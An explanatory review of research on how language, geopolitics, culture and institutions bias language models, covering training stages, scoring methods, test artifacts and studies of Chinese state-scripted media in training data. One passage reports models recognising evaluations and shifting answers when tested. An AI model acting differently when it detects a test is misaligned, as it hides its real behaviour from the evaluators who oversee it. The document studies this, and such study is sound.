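# How geopolitical, linguistic, cultural and institutional context shapes bias in language models

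## What this bias is and where context enters a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and China's DeepSeek run on these models, and people ask them political and moral questions in many languages. The answer can depend on the language. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy. The exchange comes from the work of Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *State media control influences large language models* traces such gaps to government control of the press. Tang (2026) recounts the exchange in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

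Neither reply is plainly false, and someone who saw only the Chinese one might find it careful, even scholarly. Comparing the two reveals a tilt but does not settle which reply is slanted. The team ran its original tests in 2023 and 2024, and Messing, one of its members, reports that every newer model in a rerun still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A systematic tilt like this, which changes with the language, country, culture or institutions involved, is a context-dependent bias.

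### How an assistant is made and run

Between raw text and a chatbot's reply lie five stages, and people make choices at each.

Developers begin by collecting text, mostly from the web. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English, a much larger share than most developers set aside. To comply with the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act, the team also dropped every document whose owner had opted out of collection by AI companies, and applied the opt-outs to older copies of the web. A language policy and a law therefore shaped the model's data before training began. The opt-out rule removes publishers who object and keeps those who do not, and although it takes no political side, there is no reason to expect the two groups to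 write alike.

The next stage produces the base model. Training software has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It may still respond to a question by writing more questions, as if completing an exam paper, because it has not yet been trained as an assistant. But it has learned which statements tend to follow others, and has learned this unevenly across languages. Waight and colleagues note that a prompt in a given language tends to draw more heavily on the training text in that language.

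Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the proportions. The largest Olmo 3 model spent about 47 days in base training, most of it on some 5.5 trillion tokens, and about 9 days in post-training. Those 9 days had a large effect on how it answers people. The two phases also overlap, because the Olmo team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training. A claim that a base model has or lacks a political tilt therefore depends on what its developers included in base training.

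The finished model then goes to an operator, the company or agency that puts it into a product. The operator may be the developer itself or, for example, a bank that wants a customer-service tool. It writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's message. Small changes at this stage can have large effects. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to its response software had steered the chatbot towards one political topic. Some operators also modify the model itself. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* cites documented cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local adaptation of Chinese models served to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

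Filters come last. They are separate programs that inspect the user's request or the model's draft and can block either. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, lists much the same layers, from the choice of training data to filters. The user sees only the final output, so a refusal to do what the user asked can look the same whether post-training, the system prompt or a filter produced it.

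### Four kinds of context

Geopolitical context means the relations between states, including who is at war, who is allied with whom, and where the model's own makers stand. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements had a Russian framing and half a Ukrainian one. The scale runs from −100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (complete agreement with the Russian side). Answers averaged about −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The average favoured Ukraine in every language, but how strongly it did so varied with political alliances. Among 41 donor countries, the more aid a country gave Ukraine relative to the size of its economy, the more pro-Ukrainian the answers in its language tended to be (a correlation of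 −0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging reaches the models at the first stage, through the text that developers collect, though the study does not trace any message into a training set. Post-training can also introduce geopolitical bias, because the people who choose the examples and ratings live in countries that take sides.

Linguistic context is the prompt language, meaning the language in which the user writes, and the body of text that exists in it. It enters a model when developers collect text and takes effect when a user types a question. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. With English prompts, the assistant from the French company Mistral sided against France at odds of roughly four to one. With French prompts, it sided with France at about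 1.6 to one. The English figure is unreliable because only 9% of the model's probability fell on the two permitted answers, but the reversal still suggests that prompt language affects the model's judgements.

Cultural context is the values and manners that a society shares. Some of it enters a model through the training text, but developers can also add it deliberately in post-training. For the Swiss model Apertus, its developers wrote a charter of eleven articles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The 163 Swiss residents they surveyed overwhelmingly agreed with it. To apply the charter to controversial topics, they used Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a judge to rate answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge on answers that Qwen itself had made progressively worse. The test shows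 that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not whether its ratings are biased on contested questions.

Institutional context covers laws, press systems and company rules, and it can enter at any stage. The European opt-outs acted on the text. In China, chatbot developers must comply with the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, the Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules (Zhang, 2025). American models also show traces of foreign law. When the Oversight Board asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, the model declined and cited lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch. The request came from Australia, where those Thai laws don't apply. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of what caused the refusal, and the Board's tests could not identify the stage responsible. The refusal is therefore not good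 evidence that someone at Google wrote Thai law into a rule.

In practice, geopolitical, linguistic, cultural and institutional context overlap. A page of Russian news is shaped by a language, a war and a press law at once, and a model can learn from the page without separating these influences. Researchers have to separate them if they want to know what to change.

### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic departure from a reference standard, which is the answer, or the rule for answers, that we measure against. People who use different standards can look at the same answers and disagree about which are biased. Much of the dispute over what an unbiased answer would be is a disagreement about standards.

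Some notation helps here. Engineers commonly write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. For the present subject it pays to split the prompt into parts and to name the model:

p(y | q, l, s, m)

P(y | q, l, s, m) is the probability of answer y given the question q, the prompt language l, the stated setting s and the model m. The setting is any information in the prompt about the place, the user or the task, including the operator's instructions. The model is the whole system the user interacts with, including its filters.

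Let f(y) be a score for an answer. It might record stance (for, against or neutral on an issue), favourability (how positively the answer presents a country, government or leader, compared with another answer) or simply whether the answer is a refusal. Write F(q, l, s, m) for the average score over all the answers the model might give, each weighted by its probability, and r(q, s) for the score that the reference standard calls for. Then the bias is

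B(q, l, s, m) = F(q, l, s, m) − r(q, s)

and it is context-dependent if B changes with the language, the setting, the model or the country that the question names.

Because B concerns the average, a single odd answer proves little. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The Oversight Board therefore repeated its requests. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a critical flyer four times out of five for Chile's president and three times out of five for Japan's prime minister, a difference too small to be meaningful. The same model refused all five requests about Xi Jinping, all five about the Saudi crown prince and all five about the Thai king. If it granted seven requests in ten for every target,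 as it did for Chile and Japan combined, it would refuse all five requests only about once in 400 sets, so three such sets indicate a pattern. For the same reason, Chupilkin put every statement to every model ten times in each language.

Error is also different from bias. A model that gets dates wrong, sometimes too early and sometimes too late, is unreliable but not biased. The two overlap when most of the errors favour one side. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested eleven chatbots on false claims from China and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English, where the rate was 24%. Bias can also occur without error, as the two replies about Chinese democracy suggest. Some measures don't separate the two. Euronews (2026) describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that tested Chinese and other chatbots on more than 100 political questions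 and flagged an answer as possibly censored if the model either refused or gave inaccurate information. Under that rule, an answer can be flagged when it is wrong only because the model lacks information about Chinese politics.

A good assistant should still answer some questions differently in different places. Waight and colleagues looked at public health advice across more than 59 countries and found 41 distinct vaccine schedules. A parent in one of these countries needs that country's schedule, and giving everyone the American one would be consistent but no fairer. The standard r therefore depends on the setting s. It does not depend on the language l, since a question in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries, although a language spoken almost entirely in one country is decent evidence of where the user lives. It is harder to say whether answers to political questions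 should be allowed to vary as much as vaccine advice.

If the standard, r, is the same for both languages, one can detect bias without knowing what r is. Subtracting the bias in English from the bias in Chinese cancels r and leaves the difference between the two average scores. Suppose, for illustration, that "China is not a democracy" scores 0, "it depends" scores 0.5 and "China is a democracy" scores 1. The two ChatGPT replies then differ by 0.5, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more away from the standard, whatever it is, but one can't tell which from the difference alone.

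Finding no gap between languages also doesn't show that a model is unbiased. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, which gave almost the same refusals and official stock phrases in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Comparing languages would have missed the bias in all three. DW, however, found that DeepSeek refused to discuss the dissident artist Ai Weiwei in Chinese but wrote some 700 words about him in English, so even for one company's chatbot the prompt language may or may not matter. To detect a bias that is constant across languages, a tester has to vary something else. The Oversight Board used only English and changed the leader named in q. Bladon and Bent also changed m, comparing each base model with its own post-trained version.

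Researchers give four main explanations for the gaps they find. Some think the tests themselves produce much of the measured bias. Others attribute it to the text that models learn from, to developers and the laws they work under, or to the values of a few societies, which models then reproduce wherever they are used. Researchers disagree about which of these sources matters most, what an unbiased answer would be, and whether the bias does any harm in conversations that aren't about politics.

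## The view that much of the measured bias is produced by the test

Nobody can observe a model's bias directly. Researchers choose questions, fix the form in which the model may answer and convert the answers into numbers, and each choice can push the result. Let F again be the average score of a model's answers, this time in ordinary use, and let t stand for the test. A study then reports something closer to

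M(q, l, s, m, t) = F(q, l, s, m) + a(l, m, t)

where a is the push that comes from the test. Sceptics argue that a is often larger than the gaps that studies report as bias. A constant push would do little harm to a comparison between languages, because subtraction removes it, as it removes the reference standard. The argument has most force where a changes with the language or the model, and several studies from 2026 suggest that it does.

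### How researchers turn answers into a score

In a forced-choice test the model must pick one of two labelled options. The researcher need not wait for it to write anything: software reads off the probability that the next token is A and the probability that it is B. Bladon and Bent, who used this method for their disputes between countries, took the natural logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds:

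L = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

A value of 0 means both options are equally likely, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for A, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Models often favour one position in the list, so the two researchers asked each question twice, with the countries swapped, and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives China a probability of 0.6 and Japan 0.3 when China is option A, but 0.2 and 0.7 when China is option B. The log-odds for China are +0.69 and −1.25. Averaging them cancels the model's preference for option A and leaves −0.28.

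Paired comparison works on finished answers. A judge, who may be a person or a model, sees two answers to the same question and picks the one that presents a government more positively. The usual score is a win rate, with ties counting half:

W = (wins + ½ ties) / pairs

If the Chinese-language answer wins 60 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 20, W is 0.70, where 0.50 would mean no difference in favourability. Unless the judge reads both languages, one of the answers has to be translated, and the translator's word choices affect the score.

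For free text on a single issue, a rater or a model judge can label each answer +1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral or mixed) and take the average:

S = (number for − number against) / number of answers

The score S depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about a government's record, of which 20 are favourable, 50 critical, 10 mixed and 20 refusals. S is −0.30 if refusals count as 0, −0.38 if they are left out, and −0.10 if they count as favourable to the government. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) lets readers switch between these three rules.

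The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses, and the bias is the difference in that rate between languages, leaders or countries. If a model refuses 8 of 20 requests in Chinese and 3 of 20 in English, the gap is 25 percentage points. The result depends on what researchers count as a refusal. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) read 100 replies in which models had failed to pick an option on a questionnaire. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, yet 63 went on to argue both sides and only 6 refused to answer. The same replies could therefore give a refusal rate of 95% or 6%, depending on the definition.

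A last method compares a model with people who took a survey. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used ten questions on matters such as happiness, trust and religion from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine two large international surveys. They convert each answer x to a standard score, z = (x − μ)/σ, with the human mean μ and standard deviation σ. Fixed weights then turn the ten scores into two coordinates, one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular. The distance between a model at (u₁, u₂) and a group of countries at (v₁, v₂) is

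d = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)²]

so a model at (2.0, 0.5) lies 2.5 units from a group at (0.5, −1.5). A short distance can mislead. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the answers that models gave for different countries all sat close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. A country whose people also answer near the middle would then look well represented by accident.

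### The evidence against the questionnaires

Much of the early work relied on the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice. When the team tested ten models without forcing a choice, Zephyr (a small open model) and three of the four GPT versions didn't pick an option for any statement. The most compliant model picked one for 76% of the statements.

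The team then restored the pressure to pick an option and reworded the opening question in ten ways that preserved its meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to state its opinion. Such differences were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in free text with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with when choosing from options, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. A different political position would be unlikely to change answers in the same direction across such varied statements, so the format probably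 accounts for much of the shift. Both models are now old, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, extended this criticism to tests of cultural values. They gave five large models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, such as how important religion is in one's life. They reversed the order of the options in some versions, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the populations of the 15 countries was 0.114, and changes in layout alone often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Two studies that differ only in the order of the options could therefore match the same model to different countries.

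A second experiment avoided direct questions about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the models had to say which version they preferred in each of 600 pairs. Khan and colleagues changed one feature of the task at a time, including the size of the rating scale, whether the model rated letters together or separately, and whether it had to give reasons first. Requiring reasons had an effect size of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Because the task's design affects some dimensions much more than others, no single correction would remove its influence.

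Khan and colleagues' best-known result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving people from different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of eleven countries when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option in 100% of the comparisons. The ranking therefore appeared only when the scale had no neutral option. But the experiment doesn't show that the model treats nationalities alike. Equal value is the obvious answer when a model is asked directly whose life to save, and the same model could still favour one side in a task where the comparison is less plain. The experiment is also not an exact replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika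 and colleagues fitted utility curves.

The broadest statistical case comes from psychology. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and risk-taking that contain reversed items. On a worry scale, a worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If R₁ is the average response to the ordinary items, R₂ the average response to the reversed ones and c the midpoint of the scale, then

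trait = c + ½(R₁ − R₂)
response bias = ½(R₁ + R₂) − c

On a five-point scale, a person who averages 4 on statements that describe a trait and 2 on statements that describe its opposite has a trait score of 4 and a response bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of +1, because it tends to agree whatever the statement says. Across five personality traits, response bias made up 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among about 21,000 people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. The ten proprietary models were less prone to this but not free of it. None of these tests is political, and the comparison is between models, not languages, but any political questionnaire is vulnerable to the same bias if agreeing with most of its statements moves the score in the same direction.

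Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, found that in most of 13 small models, changing the task instruction and the symbols for the options shifted answers more than rewording the question did. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting for the order and labels of survey options brought the answers closer to an even spread across the options. If the answers to a given question become nearly even after this adjustment, the original answers reflected little opinion.

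Models may also recognise a test. When Ozerov forced models to answer questions about China with yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models' written reasoning referred much more often to being evaluated and to the answer the tester expected. Recognising a test could also lead a model to show less bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different models, though a single model had written them all. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. If a model treats an obvious test as a similar instruction, it will show less bias in the test than in ordinary use.

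### A correction that reversed a result

The log-odds formula uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the model was likely to give either answer. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3 scores +0.69. A model that gives A two chances in a hundred million and B one gets the same score, even though it will almost certainly write something else. Bladon and Bent therefore also recorded the sum P(A) + P(B), which they call compliance.

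The chat version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a compliance of about three in a hundred million because of how it formats its replies, not because it refused to take sides. When the researchers let it write freely about five scenarios in each of three languages, all fifteen replies were a newline followed by a letter in brackets, with no reasoning and no sign of reluctance. The model had put practically all its probability on that opening newline. When the researchers supplied the newline and read the probabilities one step later, compliance rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. GLM's score for China was then −0.10, close to neutral, compared with −1.47 for its base model.

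Yi 1.5, from another Chinese company, 01.AI, tends to open with a bracket. It put 40% of its probability on the bracket and most of the rest on words such as "Given" and "I". Without correction, the chat model scored −0.22 on China and its base model −0.47, so post-training seemed to have moved it 0.25 towards China. When the opening bracket was supplied, compliance rose to 1.00 and the chat model's score fell to −0.72, which is 0.25 further from China than the base model. This correction changed Yi from an apparent example of developers favouring their own country to the only exception among the seven models that Bladon and Bent tested.

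The corrected figure is better but not final. It doesn't differ clearly from zero (p = 0.06), and it describes what Yi chooses after a bracket, which is how the model begins less than half the time. Bladon and Bent also had all seven chat models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing. For six of the seven, the log-odds at the moment of choice had the same sign as in the forced test, but the sizes changed. Google's Gemma went from −1.01 to −4.65, while Alibaba's Qwen, the most pro-China model in the forced test, dropped from +2.91 to +0.84. The letters that Qwen wrote averaged only +0.03, almost no preference for China, because it tended to choose the second option, B, whichever country that was.

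### Whether a question means the same in each language

Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulty as scholars who try to measure ideology or democracy. They separate four levels that AI researchers often conflate: the background concept, the systematised concept, the instrument and the measurement. "Pro-China bias" is a background concept, a loose set of meanings. A systematised concept defines it precisely, for example as "judges China's conduct more leniently than identical conduct by another country". The instrument might be a forced choice between two countries, and the measurement is the resulting number. More arithmetic won't settle an argument about Taiwan's status, because that argument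 is about the systematised concept, while an argument about newlines is about the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues also list kinds of evidence that a test is valid, two of which matter especially here. Scores should agree with those from other sound tests of the same concept (convergent validity), and they should not simply track something else, such as a tendency to choose the letter B (discriminant validity). Evidence from one setting doesn't automatically apply to another, so researchers have to check a test again in each new context, including when a questionnaire is translated.

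The specific requirement for comparing languages is measurement invariance. In Meredith's definition, which *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) applies to language models, a test has this property if

P(X | ξ, g) = P(X | ξ)

Here X is the response, ξ the underlying attitude and g the group or language. In words, two respondents with the same attitude should be equally likely to give each answer, whatever language they answer in. In the notation above, this means that a does not depend on l.

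"Yes" can mean different things in different languages when it answers a negative question. An English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", whereas a Japanese speaker who says *hai* ("yes") to the neutral form of the question confirms that he or she does not agree. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models to moral stories in six languages. They scored each reply by its opening yes or no, and again by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two scores conflicted in 3.3% of cases after plain questions and in 31.3% after negative ones. A researcher who counted only the first word would have found large differences in moral judgement between languages, but the full sentences don't show them.

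Translation raises the same problem on a larger scale. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of Agence France-Presse. If a model answers the Chinese version differently, the cause could be the language or the official register, and the study's design can't separate the two. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) audited the official Spanish version of the Political Compass and flagged ten of its 62 items for changes in meaning. Those ten accounted for 17% of the total shift between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so faulty translation explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

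Perfect invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026) notes that a widely used index of human values fails the strict form of the test across countries, and that Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the requirement. If imperfect invariance disqualified every comparison, it would also disqualify much of international survey research. A more workable requirement is that a reported gap be clearly larger than the gaps that a change of wording or translator can produce.

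### What better tests leave standing

Some researchers defend the fixed questionnaire as a consistent, practical way to compare many models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models lean the same way on different political tests. This is weaker evidence if the tests share a format, because a tendency to agree with statements would carry over from one test to the next. Most defenders of the bias findings have changed the tests rather than defend the fixed questionnaire.

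The easiest improvement is to ask each question in reverse as well. Bladon and Bent asked both which country had acted *more* justifiably and which had acted *less* justifiably, and their main analysis kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually flipped as it should. They dropped a DeepSeek model because its answers to the two opposite questions rose and fell together. Huang and colleagues did the same with "wrong" and "right". If a model calls an act wrong 60% of the time when asked "Was it wrong?" and 80% of the time when asked "Was it right?", the average, 70%, estimates its judgement, and half the difference, −10 points, measures its tendency to answer "no". Every model they tested had this tendency in every language, by 11 points on average, but its size depended on the combination of model and language. Sceptics worry about this uneven tendency, and averaging over both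 wordings removes it.

Judgements mostly converged across the question forms once the habit was removed and whole sentences were scored. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's judgements differed by 0.10 per story between two languages, while two models' judgements in the same language differed by 0.15. At least on everyday morality, the choice of model matters more than the prompt language. The stories didn't involve disputes between governments, so the result doesn't transfer to questions about China or Ukraine.

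Free-text answers have to be scored, and the judge can be biased too. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the models under test. Two other model judges agreed with it on 95.5% and 97.2% of the replies they checked, and native readers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages. Röttger and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with their own on 200 texts and found 99% to 100% agreement, but 79% of the texts expressed disagreement, so a judge that labelled every text "disagree" would also have done fairly well. The cases given to human checkers should also not be limited to convenient ones. For *Clash of Languages* (2026), a program with no access to the stance scores picked the passages for human raters, who were instructed to judge each passage's position regardless of whether they thought it was accurate. Using several judges protects against the quirks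 of any one judge but not against a slant they all share, which is a real possibility when the judges are models trained on similar text.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues give the clearest picture of which differences between languages persist when the test changes. They gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language, then repeated the exercise with new machine translations, with reworded versions and with a different political test. With the official questionnaires, 13 of the 30 differences between languages were robust to leaving out or repeating items, and the 11 most robust were each more than twice as large as their variation between runs. Twelve of the 13 kept their sign and stayed robust under the new translations. Rewording changed the results more. GPT-3.5 had stood 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in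 English, but this difference disappeared when the questions were reworded. The newer GPT-5.2 remained further left in French than in English, but by 1.7 points in one reworded version and 3.1 in another. On the second test, answers still differed by language, though not for the same models or always in the same direction.

There is good evidence that these models have a language gap, but not of how large it is. The evidence for how the models rank is even weaker, since four or five of the ten pairwise orderings reversed between English and another language, and some of those models were practically tied. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a study by Weeber and colleagues, which used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages. It discarded nine of fifteen models because they failed robustness checks, and found very few significant differences between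 languages in the other six. The gap may be small between closely related languages, or many of the gaps found elsewhere may come from models that would fail such checks.

This criticism applies least to findings that did not come from questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that match what users ask for and limiting each claim to the setting of the test. The Oversight Board used such a task when it asked models for protest flyers, and the order of answer options or the lack of a midpoint cannot explain why the refusals clustered on certain leaders. Ozerov found in free responses that most models, Chinese and American, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. A realistic task can still contain a cue that the tester overlooked. For example, a model may treat the language of a request as a sign of where the user lives. That would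 explain part of the difference in the answers, but users writing in different languages would still receive different answers.

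## The view that the bias comes from the text models learn from

If American models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, one group of researchers would trace the difference to the text the models learn from. Governments that control their media publish a great deal of free text that repeats the same phrases, while their censors remove criticism. Developers collect whatever text is easy to reach, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns to describe the government much as the government describes itself. This can happen without anyone at the AI company intending it, and even if officials have never thought about language models.

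Waight and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, add that state-owned outlets have escaped much of the financial pressure on newspapers in democracies, so they often have no paywall. Independent publishers increasingly restrict access, and some, such as the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies that use their articles without paying. If this continues, official text will make up a growing share of the news that anyone can collect for free. A reader of a chatbot's answer can't see how much it draws on such text. Stewart, a member of the team, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

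The team expects the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of text on a subject, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mostly in one country. Their evidence comes from six studies, five of them on China.

### Official wording in the training data

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the press, sends newspapers scripts to print. Members of the team had earlier traced 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 to such scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news. They call the two collections state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication.

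The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. Its Chinese part holds about 189 million documents. The researchers broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the counts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that sequence i occurs in two documents, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

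Two documents that each contain 500 distinct sequences and share 100 of them score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Chance rarely produces that much overlap. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was between 3.3% and 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather.

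Most of the matching documents share passages with official articles rather than reprinting them, and only about 12% come from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotechnology company's and a machine manufacturer's. The count of 3.1 million therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still let most of these documents through.

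Waight and colleagues used text matching to search the data for both official wording and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia text appeared in 0.13% of documents, and official wording was about 12 times as common. Princeton SPIA reports that state-scripted news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia, but this popular comparison overstates the result because it counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site and misses copies elsewhere. Text matching can't detect the criticism that censors removed, which is the other half of the argument.

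AI companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. A model can recite only a small part of what it was trained on, mostly passages that occurred many times. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other (the edit distance) was less than 40% of the length of the longer text. For example, a 25-character ending could contain nine errors and still count.

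Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Many of the official phrases are slogans, such as the call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could have learned from almost any Chinese website. The models also reproduced some passages that the researchers had picked at random from scripted articles, which is harder to explain unless the training data included those articles or copies of them.

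### Further training on scripted news

Finding official text in the training data doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. The ideal experiment would be to train a large commercial model twice, once with the official text and once without, but that is far too expensive. The third study therefore continued training Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese.

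The team trained separate copies of a model on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, non-scripted news from the same state-controlled press, and a random sample of CulturaX without state-coordinated text. They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the saved versions the same post-training in English. Each version answered, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the model without the extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

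All three sets raised favourability, so the effect of scripting has to be judged by comparing them. The second most common site in the Chinese part of CulturaX belongs to a hair-styling business, and a model trained on scripted news might differ from one trained on such pages simply because the news covers politics. The non-scripted articles rule out this explanation, since the researchers matched them to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They were published under the same system of press control, but the government didn't dictate their wording. Scripted news still had the larger effect. Because the state also controls the papers that printed the non-scripted articles, the difference between the two captures only the effect of scripting, not the other effects of press control.

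When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes. After training on 64,000 non-scripted articles, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. It also answered no after training on 64,000 scripted articles, but called China a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. It also carried over to English. The team therefore expected commercial models to answer differently in different languages.

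The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. Text that comes late in training tends to have more influence, and here the scripted articles came last. These articles also made up all of the added text, whereas in CulturaX even loose matches make up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues point out the ordering problem and describe the result as a plausible mechanism. They got the same result with the newer Llama 3.1.

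### Commercial models and real users' questions

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered political questions in both Chinese and English. The researchers translated each answer into the other language, so that raters could compare both answers in one language without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in question. On 70 questions about China, they picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, close to chance, though the raters clearly favored the Chinese-language answer on some of those questions and the English-language answer on others.

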